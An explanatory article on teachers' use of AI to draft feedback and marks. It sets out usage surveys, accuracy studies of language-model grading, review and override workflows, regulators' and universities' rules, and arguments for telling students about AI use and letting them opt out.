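# AI-generated feedback in education: teacher review, override and disclosure to students

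## What AI feedback is and which safeguards are at issue

AI feedback is commentary on a student's work that an AI system writes, wholly or in part. It may be a closing paragraph on an essay, notes in the margin, or a judgement on each line of a marking scheme. Most of these systems are now large language models, which are programs that learn to generate text from very large collections of it. Dedicated marking products exist, but Wespieser found in *From novelty to normal* that most teachers in England still rely on general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. These chatbots do not require a teacher to approve a comment before a student sees it. Schools and universities that permit AI feedback therefore usually set conditions, chiefly that a teacher checks the comments and can change them, and often that students know AI was used.

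How strict those conditions need to be depends partly on whether the AI produces comments, which describe a work's strengths and weaknesses and how to improve it, or marks, which place the work on a scale. It also depends on whether the assessment is formative, meaning that it helps a student improve, or summative, meaning that it produces a mark that counts. A misleading comment on a draft may waste an evening of revision, while a wrong mark in a final examination can change a degree result. Some university rules reflect these distinctions. According to Internet Policy Review's *University AI updates need renewed academic approval*, the University of Sydney prohibits AI-driven marks in summative work but permits approved AI tools for formative assessment and feedback. The University of Melbourne lets staff use AI to help evaluate students' work if they review the output and remain responsible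 for the judgement.

### How many teachers use it

Surveys of schoolteachers mostly cover marking, and the share of teachers who use AI for it is still low. The National Education Union's *State of education* survey of 9,408 teachers in English state schools, from February 2026, found that 76% used AI tools in their daily work and 7% used them for marking. Among secondary teachers, the share using them for marking rose from 6% to 10% in a year. *AI use ‘cuts teacher workload but not hours worked’, study suggests* (Kenney) reports a YouGov poll of 1,033 UK teachers. Of those who used AI, 8% marked or graded pupils' work with it and 39% wrote pupil reports with it. Use looks higher in the US, where 16% of the more than 2,000 public school teachers surveyed for Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025) used AI tools to grade at least once a month.

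Teachers' use of AI to write comments is harder to measure separately. For schools, the closest data come from TALIS, the OECD's international teacher survey. Euronews (2025) reported that, among teachers who used AI, 31% used it to generate text for student feedback or messages to parents, and 26% used it to assess or mark work. The data date from 2024, when about a third of teachers used AI for work, according to the OECD. Roughly one in ten teachers therefore used AI for each purpose, and that share has probably grown.

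A University of British Columbia survey found that, of 288 faculty members who used generative AI in their teaching, 18% drafted feedback with it and 7% graded with it. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *AI's Effect on Grading, Assessment, and Course Evaluation* cites an American survey in which 11% of faculty used AI to grade at some level. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analysed educators' conversations with it and told NPR, in a story carried by Connecticut Public (2025), that those who graded with Claude often automated large parts of the work. Yet the 22 faculty members Anthropic surveyed rated grading as the task Claude did least effectively.

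Ash and Senseman report in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* that 58% of 2,069 American public school teachers surveyed in early 2026 had received no guidance, written or spoken, on using AI for grading and feedback.

### How a model turns an essay into comments

Suppose a second-year psychology student submits an essay on whether juries should trust eyewitnesses. Her teacher, or software acting for him, assembles a prompt, which is the text the model receives. It contains the essay, the question and usually a rubric, which lists the marking criteria and describes what earns credit under each. It may also contain a model answer or essays that people have already marked, and it ends with instructions about the task, length and tone. Marking products collect the same materials through a form. For example, Jisc's *EduMark AI* (2025) describes a tool that has fields for rubrics,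 exam papers, answer sheets and marking schemes, and displays the feedback beside the uploaded files.

The model then generates its response one fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of the text before it. A sentence such as "your third paragraph needs more evidence" appears because the prompt and the patterns in the training data make it probable. Many current models generate intermediate reasoning first, which can improve the result, but they produce that reasoning the same way. A comment can therefore be fluent and specific but wrong about the student's essay.

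What goes into the prompt matters a great deal. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five models mark 1,151 answers to school and textbook physics questions under three conditions. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. With no model solution to refer to, their combined mark missed the human mark by an average of 12.7% of the marks available. A correct solution cut the error to 8.3%. A deliberately corrupted solution, with a flipped sign or a number ten times too large, raised it to 31.6%, because the models penalised right answers that differed from the wrong reference. A slip in a teacher's marking scheme could thus spread to the feedback of a whole class. (The answers came from older AI models, not from students, so the researchers treat the accuracy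 figures as an upper bound.)

### What goes wrong, and how often

Some failures are errors of fact. Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash on photographed solutions from two university courses. When a student wrote a rounded decimal instead of a fraction, the models sometimes miscalculated and marked a correct answer wrong. They also invented text that was not on the page, occasionally text resembling the reference solution, which inflated the score.

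A model can also transcribe the work correctly but misapply the criteria. One rubric explicitly allowed an answer with its sign reversed, but GPT-5.1 sometimes rejected such answers. In other cases, models gave full credit when only some of the required elements were present.

Missing context is a different problem, because reading the essay better won't supply it. A teacher may know that the student has just changed course, or that last week's seminar settled a point the essay leaves out. In *How AI Could Help or Hurt Student Testing* (Peetz Stephens, 2026), Victor Lee of Stanford University gives this lack of knowledge about individual students as a reason not to leave decisions to AI. Feedback may also be biased; for example, comments may change depending on how the student is described. Even an accurate comment can be too harsh for a beginner, too flattering to be useful, or too long.

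The rates vary widely with the kind of work. In the handwriting study, the models agreed with the human marker on 87% to 99% of rubric items, depending on the model and the question. Feedback usually covers several items, so a student is more likely to get an error somewhere than on any one item. On a five-item rubric with 89% accuracy per item, only about 56% of students would get error-free feedback if errors were independent. Errors probably cluster in the blurry photographs, so the true share should be higher. Most of the best model's errors came from misreading the image, which typed work would avoid. Levine and colleagues judged that model, Gemini 3 Flash, accurate enough for practice problems if students know the feedback may contain mistakes, but not for high-stakes use.

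Essays are harder for AI to mark. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a study led from the University of Cambridge, compared AI marks with the official marks on 761 undergraduate psychology essays from three English universities. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, using the best-performing of 27 prompt designs for each model. Even with the three models' marks combined, AI and human markers agreed on the degree band (first, upper second and so on) for only 63% of essays at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. The average gap between AI and official marks was 5.2 out of 100 at Cambridge and Nottingham, and 8.3 at Manchester Metropolitan. Human markers also disagree about essays, and on one measure the Cambridge result was close to the agreement expected between two human markers.

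The direction of the errors is more troubling than their size. Every model pulled marks towards the middle, scoring an essay several points too low if people had given it 75 and several points too high if they had given it 50. The models also rewarded length, complex sentences and varied vocabulary, which had almost no relationship with the human marks. Deborah Talmi, who led the project, warned in the University of Cambridge's announcement that heavy reliance on current models would produce grading that "underestimates brilliance". Adding a second model would not provide much of a check, because the three models agreed with one another more closely than with the human markers, and combining them did not remove the pull to the middle.

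Yeadon and colleagues found almost no relation between how models and people ranked physics essays. Showing the models some marked examples raised their average mark from 52.4 to 64.0, close to the human average of 66.3, but did not improve the ranking. However, the five human markers barely agreed with one another on the order (their average rank correlation was 0.054, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), so it is unclear whether the models marked poorly or the essays were hard for anyone to rank.

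These figures apply to particular model versions, which companies replace within months. They also concern marks or rubric decisions more than written comments, for which the direct evidence is sparser and older. In a 2024 comparison of human and ChatGPT feedback on 200 secondary school essays, summarised by Internet Policy Review, the human comments scored higher on four of five qualities, though the differences were fairly small. In OpRaise's focus groups, 25 staff and students struggled to tell human from AI comments of equal length. Without a length limit, the AI wrote three to eight times as much as the human markers, and some participants found the extra length off-putting.

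### One essay, four workflows

The AI's comments on the eyewitness essay might contain one mistake, criticising the student for ignoring research on stress that she discusses in her fourth paragraph. What happens to that mistake depends on how the institution arranges the work.

If the AI's comments go straight to the student, only she can catch a mistake in them. She is well placed to notice when a comment misdescribes her essay, since she knows what she wrote. But if the AI misdescribed a famous experiment, she might believe it and repeat the error in her next essay. Her teacher may never see the comments unless she shows them to him.

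In review before release, the teacher receives the AI's comments as a draft and approves, edits or rejects them before the student sees any. Policies often call this having a "human in the loop". If the AI makes a mistaken but plausible criticism of an essay, a teacher who checks the draft without reading the essay has no reason to remove it.

Parallel marking reverses that order. The teacher reads the essay and records his own judgement before he opens the AI's output. If he has just noted that the paragraph on stress was the best part of the essay, the AI's criticism of it will look wrong to him at once. This order is meant to limit anchoring, the tendency of a number or draft someone has already seen to influence their later judgement. The teacher then decides what the student receives, and may include points from the AI that he had missed.

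AI can also serve as a second marker. The teacher marks and comments on the essay without AI, the system marks it separately, and software compares the two marks. If they differ by more than some threshold, say ten marks, a person reviews the essay again. Otherwise nobody acts on the AI's output, and the student gets only human comments. The mistake about stress matters only if it shifts the AI's mark enough to push the gap past the threshold. Since the AI's marks are pulled towards the middle, such a system would tend to flag the best and the worst essays, often because the AI, not the teacher, had misjudged them. OpRaise's advisory board accepted AI in this role on the understanding that a large discrepancy leads to human review and never to the AI's mark replacing the teacher's.

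### The safeguards

Policies combine these workflows with five safeguards, which differ in who has to act and at what point.

| Safeguard | Who acts | When | Failure it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before release | The teacher | After the AI has drafted, before the student sees anything | A wrong, unfair or badly worded comment reaches the student |
| Override | The teacher | Before or after release | An AI comment or mark stands although the teacher disagrees with it |
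| Disclosure | The teacher or the institution | Before submission, or along with the feedback | The student takes AI comments for the teacher's own and trusts them accordingly |
| Opt-out | The student | Before the AI processes the work | The student must accept AI feedback or go without any |
| Appeal | The student asks, the institution decides | After the feedback or mark arrives | An error that everyone missed becomes final |

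Policies often include both review and override, but either can exist without the other. On the platform where Levine and colleagues built their grader, a human mark always takes precedence over the AI's, but this rule does not require anyone to check the AI's mark. A review can also change nothing. An article in Internet Policy Review gives the hypothetical example of a lecturer who clicks "Confirm" on a grade for which the software has supplied both the score and the rationale. A policy that requires only human approval would count this as review.

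Any benefit from disclosure comes from changing how the student uses a comment, since the comment itself stays the same. A notice can be general, such as a line in the course handbook saying that staff may use AI, or specific, stating that AI drafted these particular comments and a named teacher edited them. Only a specific notice lets the student judge how carefully to check the advice.

Students can opt out of AI feedback only if they know it is being used. They need access to feedback from a person, at about the same time and of about the same quality; otherwise, refusing AI means giving up feedback. An opt-out also serves students who object to AI for reasons other than accuracy. Some students in OpRaise's focus groups said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work, and a more accurate model might not resolve that objection.

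Appeal is the last safeguard and the hardest for the student to use, because she must suspect an error, explain it and be willing to challenge her teacher. She could easily do this for the missing paragraph on stress, but it would be much harder to show that a model had marked down an original argument because it was plainly written.

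## The case for AI drafts with a teacher's review and final say

Regulators, awarding bodies and several universities largely agree that AI may draft comments, and in some settings propose marks, but that a qualified person must review the draft, may change or reject it, and remains responsible for what the student receives. Someone who thinks AI marks badly can still hold this view, since the claim is only that teachers can use an unreliable draft safely if they supply the judgement themselves.

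### What the rules require

In September 2023 Ofqual, which regulates GCSEs, A levels and many vocational qualifications in England, told the organisations that award them that they may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. Ofqual (2024) explained in a policy paper the following April that its regulations require human judgement in marking decisions. As a precaution, it also wanted to avoid the risk that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency about how marks are decided could make results unfair, since results greatly affect what students can do next. Awarding organisations may still use AI alongside human markers, for example to check the quality of their marking.

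Ofqual restated the rule in January 2026. Two of its staff wrote in Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) that AI is "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking", though promising for quality assurance and for training markers. In July 2026 Ofqual revised the policy paper, giving more space to efficiency, innovation and growth in its new summary. The rule itself seems unchanged, since Ofqual described its regulatory approach as "the same" in a notice to the sector, reprinted for teachers of deaf children in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

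Marking can involve human judgement, in Ofqual's sense, without a person looking at every answer. If experts have fixed the marking rules in advance and the software cannot depart from them, as in a machine-marked multiple-choice test, Ofqual does not count the software as AI. The experts exercised their judgement when they wrote the rules. Teachers cannot do the same with a language model, because a rubric in the prompt makes some outputs more likely without ruling the others out. *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026) reports a speech in which Sir Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, similarly said that AI can go beyond the rules people first set for it, particularly in cases they did not anticipate. Teachers therefore have to apply their judgement to the model's output.

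It is less clear how much judgement the reviewer must exercise, but Ofqual's definition of an assessor gives some indication. According to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, an assessor is a person who marks work or reviews marking, and who uses criteria to judge the level a learner has reached. A teacher who only reviews could therefore still be an assessor, but probably not if they approve a plausible draft without checking the work against the criteria.

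City & Guilds, which awards vocational qualifications, has turned the principle into instructions for its centres, the colleges and training providers that teach its courses and mark much of the work. Its *Using AI with confidence*, which covers summative assessment, requires assessors to review every submission in full and check the AI's output for factual accuracy, bias and fit with the assessment criteria. Centres must train assessors, audit the AI's output regularly, and give guidance on what to do when an assessor disagrees with that output, including whom to refer the case to. Assessors stay accountable for the feedback as well as the marks.

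Another vocational awarding body, NCFE, imposes the same duty of full review. NCFE's *Using AI with confidence* shares its title and much of its wording with the City & Guilds guide, so the two are better evidence that one rule is widely used than that two organisations reached it independently. NCFE's *Using AI to assist marking and feedback* adds that centres need no permission to mark with AI assistance, but must tell the quality assurer who checks their assessment on NCFE's behalf. NCFE's own examiners, who mark its external assessments, do not use AI assistance.

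Teachers also mark coursework for GCSEs and A levels. The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the large exam boards, covers their use of AI for this marking in *AI Use in Assessments* (2025). In November 2026, Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at St Paul's Girls' School in London, called the guidance preposterous, according to Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots*. He argued that no evidence supports marking with general-purpose chatbots, that teachers have had no training in it, and that nothing restricts which chatbot they choose. JCQ replied that AI must never be the "sole or primary" means of marking and that an expert must stay involved. City & Guilds and NCFE both require training, which partly answers his complaint about it. Neither names approved products, but City & Guilds requires centres to choose systems that minimise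 the risk of leaking learners' data.

Government ministers have not fully agreed with the regulator. Head Topics reports that Lucy Powell, the Education Secretary, had told Parliament she did not believe AI had a place in marking students' work, while her department says AI can reduce teachers' workload if they use it safely and keep the final judgement.

### Where the rules differ

The most important difference is what the teacher has to read. City & Guilds and NCFE require assessors to read the student's whole submission. The University of Melbourne, as Internet Policy Review describes its rule, requires staff to review the AI's output, which a lecturer could do without opening the essay. If the AI makes its mistaken comment about stress in the eyewitness essay, an assessor following the City & Guilds rule will at least have seen the paragraph the AI overlooked, while a lecturer who reads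 only the AI's draft will not.

City & Guilds does not tell assessors whether to read the essay or the AI's comments first. The order could affect compliance as well as the quality of the review, because the rules in England describe the forbidden use of AI in different ways. Ofqual's 2024 policy rules out AI as the *sole* marker. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper published by Ofqual, Williamson (2026) writes that using AI as a "sole or primary marker" would break the current regulations, and JCQ has used almost the same words. Williamson discusses AI as the primary marker even in a design where a person second-marks every response. On that usage, a college where AI proposes each mark and an assessor then checks it might be in breach, even if it followed the City & Guilds guide closely.

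The conflict goes away if the assessor decides the mark from their own reading and treats the AI's output only as information. But someone who sees only the finished mark can't tell whether the assessor or the AI decided it. The problem is smaller for comments, since Ofqual's rule concerns marks.

City & Guilds and NCFE require assessors to review every submission, not just a sample. Ofqual's 2024 policy does not set the proportion that a person must check. Williamson considers several designs for a hypothetical system in which AI marks first, such as having people mark all the responses again, having them mark only some again, or having experts monitor only the statistical pattern of the marks. She treats how much human involvement accountability requires as an open regulatory question.

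Some in the assessment industry favour a more selective approach. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* describes a project in which AI agreed with moderated benchmark marks on more than 91% of tens of thousands of responses. The system referred responses to people when its confidence was low. Agreement of 91% would still leave about 900 disagreements in every 10,000 responses, and selective review catches those only if the system tends to be unsure when it is wrong. Williamson warns that the confidence measures of current models do not necessarily reflect their accuracy. The association doesn't name the project or report how many of the disagreements reached a human reviewer, so the 91% figure doesn't show whether selective review is enough.

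City & Guilds is less strict about recording a teacher's review than about requiring one. Each centre must explain its use of AI in its assessment policy and mention it during external quality assurance, but noting in the marking record how the assessor verified the AI's output is only best practice. A centre can therefore comply without any record of whether a teacher read a particular essay. If the student complains six months later, the college may have little evidence beyond the teacher's memory. Centres also do not have to count how often assessors change the AI's drafts, which would be an easy, if imperfect, way to check whether anyone is really reviewing them.

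Some places treat AI comments more leniently than AI marks, but they draw the distinction differently. The University of Sydney distinguishes partly by output, banning AI-driven marks in summative work, though Internet Policy Review's summary of the rule doesn't make clear whether it permits AI feedback on a summative essay. NCFE distinguishes by stakes. It requires full review of summative work, for both marks and comments, but lets centres decide how to use AI in formative assessment. A college could therefore send unreviewed AI comments on a practice essay without breaking NCFE's rule, but would have to read the final version in full before commenting on it.

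Any rule that is more lenient on comments also depends on the tool continuing to produce only comments. Biranchi Poudyal, a doctoral researcher at Charles Darwin University, argues in Internet Policy Review that a university should approve a tool again if an update moves it from feedback to grading, changes its role in misconduct decisions, or delays the point at which a person intervenes. Such a delay is easy to overlook because the lecturer is still "reviewing" in the sense the university originally approved.

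### The argument for review

The reasoning behind these rules runs roughly as follows.

1. AI drafts contain errors that matter to students.
2. Teachers know things about the work, the course or the student that the AI does not.
3. A teacher who reviews a draft will therefore find and correct enough of its errors.
4. Students are entitled to a judgement that somebody can explain and answer for.
5. A teacher who has reviewed the draft can explain it and answer for it.

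Therefore, AI drafts are acceptable if a teacher reviews them, can override them and remains responsible. Steps 1 to 3 are empirical claims. Step 4 concerns what institutions owe their students, and step 5 is partly empirical and partly about how institutions assign responsibility.

The errors on handwritten mathematics and undergraduate essays are good evidence for step 1, at least for marks. Williamson adds that a language model may give different outputs for the same answer, so two students who write the same thing could receive different marks or advice. Ofqual's conditions require assessors to apply criteria consistently as well as accurately. Accuracy figures can hide this inconsistency, and a teacher who saw either result alone might find it defensible.

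Human markers are inconsistent too. The e-Assessment Association points out that double marking and moderation exist because examiners tire and their standards drift. This is a fair objection to treating human marking as perfect, but a weaker one to teacher review, whose supporters need to show only that AI and teacher together do better than AI alone. Testing the model by itself would not show this, and Williamson concludes that monitoring should look at the whole process, including how well the human and AI contributions work together.

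Step 2 is more plausible in some settings than others. Bianka Malecka, an academic developer, argues in the University of Sydney's *The partnership approach* that human feedback is irreplaceable because a person can supply context, answer questions about what a comment means, and recognise when a student needs support or encouragement that the work does not reveal. Her article doesn't test this argument, but it fits a class teacher who has taught the same 25 pupils since September. It fits less well where a university marks anonymously, and hardly at all where an examiner never meets the candidates. Ofqual therefore argues instead that students expect trained examiners who understand the subject and the criteria. Such knowledge helps an examiner catch a misreading of the mark scheme, but an examiner who has it still won't know that a student has just changed course.

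A teacher's knowledge of the student adds most to formative comments, but NCFE leaves review of those comments to the centre. A bad formative comment usually does less harm than a bad summative one, and the student can ask about it in the next lesson. An institution that cares mainly about preventing serious harm will therefore concentrate review on summative work, while one that cares mainly about fitting advice to the student has more reason to review practice essays.

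Even if the AI never made a mistake, teachers would have another reason to read the work, because they learn about their students by marking. The City & Guilds guide warns that AI must not weaken this connection and says centres must monitor whether it does. A psychology teacher who reads 30 essays on eyewitnesses may notice that half the class confuses a witness's confidence with accuracy, and change next week's lesson. He would probably miss this if he read only the AI's comments, unless the AI reported the pattern. Williamson raises a related concern that markers may lose expertise if they do less marking. Both points favour reading the student's work over reading the AI's draft, but neither shows that AI should write the draft.

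The case depends mostly on step 3. City & Guilds states that full review "ensures" that assessors keep control and uphold quality, but its guide cites no test of this claim. To correct the mistaken comment about stress, the teacher has to notice that it conflicts with the essay, trust his own reading over a fluent alternative, and make the effort to change it. A right of override covers only the last of these. If he finds the criticism reasonable and leaves it in, the student still receives the wrong advice, even though the policy allowed him to change it.

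The accountability argument in steps 4 and 5 does not depend on the teacher catching every error. Students in England can challenge exam marking and obtain a review, which Ofqual regards as a basic principle of fairness. An AI system's explanation of a mark may be unreliable or unavailable, so a student would struggle to know what to dispute. Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework* reports that Bauckham gave MPs the same reason in January 2026, saying that AI marking still makes mistakes and is hard to challenge. A language model will justify a mark on request, but the justification is newly generated text and need not describe what led to the mark. Even specialist methods for explaining a model's output can mislead, according to Williamson.

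A teacher can usually do better. He can point to a paragraph, explain which criterion it failed to meet, listen to the student's reply and change his mind, but only if he formed a view of the paragraph. If he approved the draft after a glance, he would have to work out his reasons after the complaint arrived, and they might not be the reasons for the comment. City & Guilds can make assessors accountable by declaring them so, but the declaration doesn't enable them to explain comments they neither wrote nor checked against the work, so the duty to read matters to step 5 as well as to step 3.

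Supporters of review usually hope that the arrangement will save time as well as be acceptable. Bauckham (2026), in *Ofqual boss*, grants that AI could free teachers to concentrate on teaching. City & Guilds and NCFE concede that reading every submission in full may reduce the saving, and Williamson expects it to be hard to add human review without cancelling the efficiency gains. Even if all five steps are sound, the arrangement may not be worth the trouble.

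### A lasting principle or a precaution

If AI marking became accurate, free of serious bias and easy to explain, Ofqual's precautionary reason for its rule would weaken. Its other reason, that its regulations require human judgement, would remain until it changed them. Ofqual's 2024 policy leaves open the possibility of accepting AI as a sole marker, but only after further evidence. Williamson goes a little further. She accepts that there are principled arguments for automated marking in high-stakes qualifications, given the right conditions and safeguards, but wants evidence specific to the qualification, the candidates and the type of question. Bauckham's public language suggests a firmer commitment to human control. Dyson quotes him as planning to say that AI will have an important place, "but we must remain in charge".

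The two readings lead to different policies as models improve. Someone who sees review as a precaution should be willing to relax it where the evidence is strong enough, perhaps checking only a sample of short mathematics answers while still reading every English essay. Someone who thinks students are owed a human judgement would have the teacher keep reading both, however low the error rate.

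## The case for telling students and giving them a choice

A student sees only the finished comments and can't tell whether her teacher wrote them, edited them or just glanced at them. Several universities therefore also require staff to tell students when they use AI on their work, and sometimes to let them refuse. These requirements reflect the view that a student may have a fair complaint about AI feedback even if every comment in it is correct.

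### Students who found out by accident

In autumn 2024, Marie, a student at Southern New Hampshire University, received an A for a three-page anthropology essay. In the space for comments, her professor had accidentally posted an exchange with ChatGPT that contained the marking rubric and a request for some "really nice feedback". Hill (2025) reports in *The Professors Are Using ChatGPT, and Some Students Aren't Happy About It* that Marie concluded the professor hadn't read the essay. The professor told her that she did read her students' essays and used ChatGPT as a guide, which the university permitted. After a second professor appeared to use ChatGPT for feedback, Marie moved to another university.

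If the professor's account is accurate, she had read the work, as the stricter review rules require, and Marie still felt wronged. An explanation at the start of the course might have helped, because Marie would have heard it before she had a reason to doubt it.

In *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, Swanson (2026), who teaches engineering, describes a student who thanked him for an encouraging comment that had led the student to redo an assignment. Swanson had never seen the comment, because his tool had returned it automatically. He found nothing inaccurate in it, but he removed the automatic return because the student had taken the comment as a teacher's judgement when no teacher had made it. His remedy was review, and he writes that he would have felt differently if he had read and confirmed the comment first. Swanson's students know that he built an AI tool, yet this one still credited him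 with the comment, so general awareness of AI may do little to help a student tell who wrote a particular comment.

Other students suspect AI but cannot prove it. OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) summarises a complaint to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the student complaints ombudsman for England and Wales. An MBA student found the feedback on their dissertation too generic to be useful, and an AI detector had classed part of the feedback as AI-written. The university replied that the marker had used a standard template and no AI. The ombudsman rejected the complaint, finding it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account than to the result of an unreliable detector. Nobody established that AI wrote the feedback, but the dispute suggests that routine disclosure could also help markers who did not use AI, since a university that always declares AI use can tell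 students when there was none.

The best-known complaints concern teaching materials, not feedback. Hill's article opens with Ella Stapleton, who found an instruction to ChatGPT in her lecture notes at Northeastern University and unsuccessfully sought a refund of more than $8,000 in tuition fees. Semafor's *UK college students raise concerns over AI-generated coursework* (2025) describes students at the University of Staffordshire who objected to slides they believed AI had written. These students had reason to ask what they were paying for, but software had not judged their work. Paul Shovlin, an English professor and AI fellow at Ohio University, told Hill that he accepted AI-generated slides if the professor edits them, much as professors already use publishers' materials. But he sympathised with Marie, because he thinks instructors add value through feedback, by reading and responding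 to a student's words as people.

### Four arguments for different duties

Shovlin's remark points to an argument from respect. The student submits her essay expecting a particular person to read it and respond. If software supplies part of the response and nobody tells her, she has a false belief about who judged her work, even if the advice is good. This argument supports telling her what the AI and her teacher each did. It gives less support to a right to refuse AI feedback, since examination candidates don't choose their examiners and few people think this disrespects them. The case for letting her refuse is stronger if she objects to AI itself, for example on environmental grounds, because explaining how her teacher uses it would not address her objection.

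Another argument for disclosure is consistency, since universities commonly require students to declare their use of AI. The University of Exeter's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence in Marking and Feedback*, published in May 2026, requires markers to be transparent "just as we require transparency from students". Imperial College London strictly regulates students' use of AI but has no enforceable rules on how staff must inform students about AI in marking, according to *How do Imperial educators use AI for assessment?* (Daka, 2026), an article in the college's student newspaper. *King's guidance on generative AI for teaching, assessment and feedback*, from King's College London, cites a survey of more than 6,000 students in which respondents saw AI comments as ethically inconsistent, especially where staff discouraged students from using AI.

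The two situations differ because students declare AI use partly so that the university can find out what they can do themselves, while nobody is grading the teacher. The consistency argument is therefore strongest where the rule for students is about honest attribution. The University of Minnesota takes this approach, encouraging instructors to model the attribution they expect from students. Consistency also limits what staff must declare. If students may use a spell-checker without mentioning it, their teachers may too, and *LSE Principles and Guidance for AI-assisted Marking & Feedback* (Gordon and Walker, 2025) exempts spelling and grammar tools from the London School of Economics' rules. Consistency doesn't give students a right to refuse AI feedback either, since a teacher can't normally refuse to mark an essay because its author declared a permitted use of AI.

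Students also need to know how far to trust a comment. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* reports that when researchers had ChatGPT mark 50 undergraduate bioscience essays, its marks clustered towards the middle, as OpRaise also found. If AI comments follow the same pattern, a student with a weak draft should discount the praise, but she can do so only if she knows an AI wrote it. Swanson finds that his students readily tell him when the AI got something wrong, though they rarely say the same of him. Several recovered points that the tool had deducted because a screenshot cut off part of their work. This is one teacher's impression, but it shows how students can use disclosure to challenge mistakes. To do that, they need to see the disclosure beside the comment when they read it.

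The last argument is that students should decide whether their essays are uploaded to an AI tool. Minnesota and Exeter both treat a student's work as the student's intellectual property. Minnesota tells instructors to obtain consent before uploading it to an AI tool and says students have the right to refuse. King's prohibits uploading student work without explicit consent. A university's approval of a tool doesn't fully address this concern. Schneider (2026) warns in *AI-assisted Grading and Feedback* that approved tools are "not the whole compliance story", and questions such as copyright remain. Instructors have to ask permission before the upload, because a notice attached to the feedback comes too late for the student to refuse.

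Students' control over their work and their knowledge of who wrote the comments can be entirely separate issues. In one of Gordon and Walker's examples, a lecturer with more than 100 essays writes an anonymised summary of how each student met the criteria, and Microsoft's Copilot turns the summary into feedback. The lecturer uploads no student work, so the argument from control hardly applies, but AI still composes the comments. A student could also agree to have her work uploaded and never learn which of the comments on it AI had drafted.

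### From a course notice to prior consent

The table lists the proposed duties from least to most restrictive for the teacher, with the eyewitness essay as the example.

| Duty | What the student gets | Argument that best supports it |
|---|---|---|
| General course notice | A line in the handbook stating that staff may use AI to help write feedback | Respect, at a minimum |
| Label on each comment | "Drafted by AI" beside the criticism about stress | Knowing how far to trust the comment |
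| Account of who did what | A note that AI drafted the comments, and that her teacher read the essay, cut one criticism and added the last paragraph | Respect and consistency |
| Opt-out with equivalent feedback | Comments from her teacher alone, as prompt and as full as everyone else's | Respect for an objection to AI itself |
| Prior consent | No upload of the essay unless she agrees | Control over her work |

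General notices vary in how much they tell students. The University of Birmingham's *Student-facing Module Statement on AI Marking and Feedback* sets a fairly high standard, under which staff should explain why and how they use AI, make clear that academics remain responsible, and address privacy concerns. Birmingham's sample notice, from a skills award outside its degree programmes, tells students that a member of staff will still review every submission and that no data will pass to OpenAI. But it says only that their work "may" go into an AI tool, so students still don't know whether it did. Swanson advises against this wording and says schools should state plainly that AI drafts the comments and grades and the teacher reviews them. He would also tell students where their work goes and whether anyone stores it or trains models on it.

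Jisc, the UK education technology body, found in its year-long pilot of AI marking and feedback that colleges and universities struggled with how to tell people about it. Participants jointly developed a "student communication pack" in response, according to Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach*. A pack probably works best as material for a conversation, since Jisc's *The Value of Student Consent* (2026) reports that students generally responded best when their own teachers explained the benefits, the procedure and the precautions. Several institutions also held student panels or open meetings, which often led them to change their plans. Students tend to oppose AI marking vehemently in surveys, but in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), Jim Dickinson gives these answers little weight because the questions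 rarely specify what sort of marking is involved or whether a person takes part.

Jisc's *Ethics, in Principle and Practice* (2026) describes a traffic-light labelling system that a participant from Swansea University suggested. Green would mean that the marker used no AI. Amber would mean that an educator had reviewed and extensively edited AI-assisted feedback. Red could mean either that a person had quickly checked the work and the feedback or that no person had taken part. An institution would have to choose one meaning for red, since a student deciding whether to rely on a comment needs to know whether anybody checked it. The scheme also has no colour for a teacher who reads the essay closely, finds the AI's draft sound and changes nothing, because amber implies extensive editing and red implies a quick check or none.

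A fuller account avoids reducing the teacher's work to one colour. Exeter gives its markers a template with tick-boxes for whether AI checked spelling and grammar, adjusted the tone or confirmed that the feedback matched the marking criteria, plus a space for other uses. It has no place to record what the marker changed. This matters little at Exeter, where most of the permitted uses start with feedback or notes that a person has written. The template therefore opens with a statement to students that a human marker wrote their feedback. A college where AI writes the first draft could not honestly copy that statement, and its students would have more reason to want to know what the teacher changed.

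An opt-out gives students a choice as well as information. Minnesota's questions for instructors include whether students may refuse AI feedback for ethical, environmental or personal reasons, and how those who refuse will receive equivalent opportunities for feedback. The document, which is guidance rather than policy, also recommends letting students who object choose a human reader. In Jisc's pilot, institutions that offered an opt-in or opt-out generally found the extra administration manageable if they planned ahead, but Jisc doubts it would remain so once AI became standard practice. Some pilots also made refusals unusually easy to accommodate. The University of Portsmouth's *Can Copilot be your Wingman for Marking and Feedback?* describes one in which students could exclude their submissions. Staff had already marked the work and never showed students the AI's output, so nobody had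 to write replacement feedback.

How much work an opt-out adds depends on how carefully the teacher would otherwise have reviewed the AI's draft. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, imagines 50 students who each write a 1,500-word essay and receive 200 words of comments. The lecturer reads 75,000 words and writes 10,000. At Exeter, where a subject expert must read the work anyway, each student who opted out of AI drafting would add only the work of writing 200 words unaided. If the lecturer had planned to skim the AI's comments without reading the essays, each opt-out would also add a full essay to read. A department that says it doesn't have time for an opt-out may therefore expect its staff to read little of their students' work.

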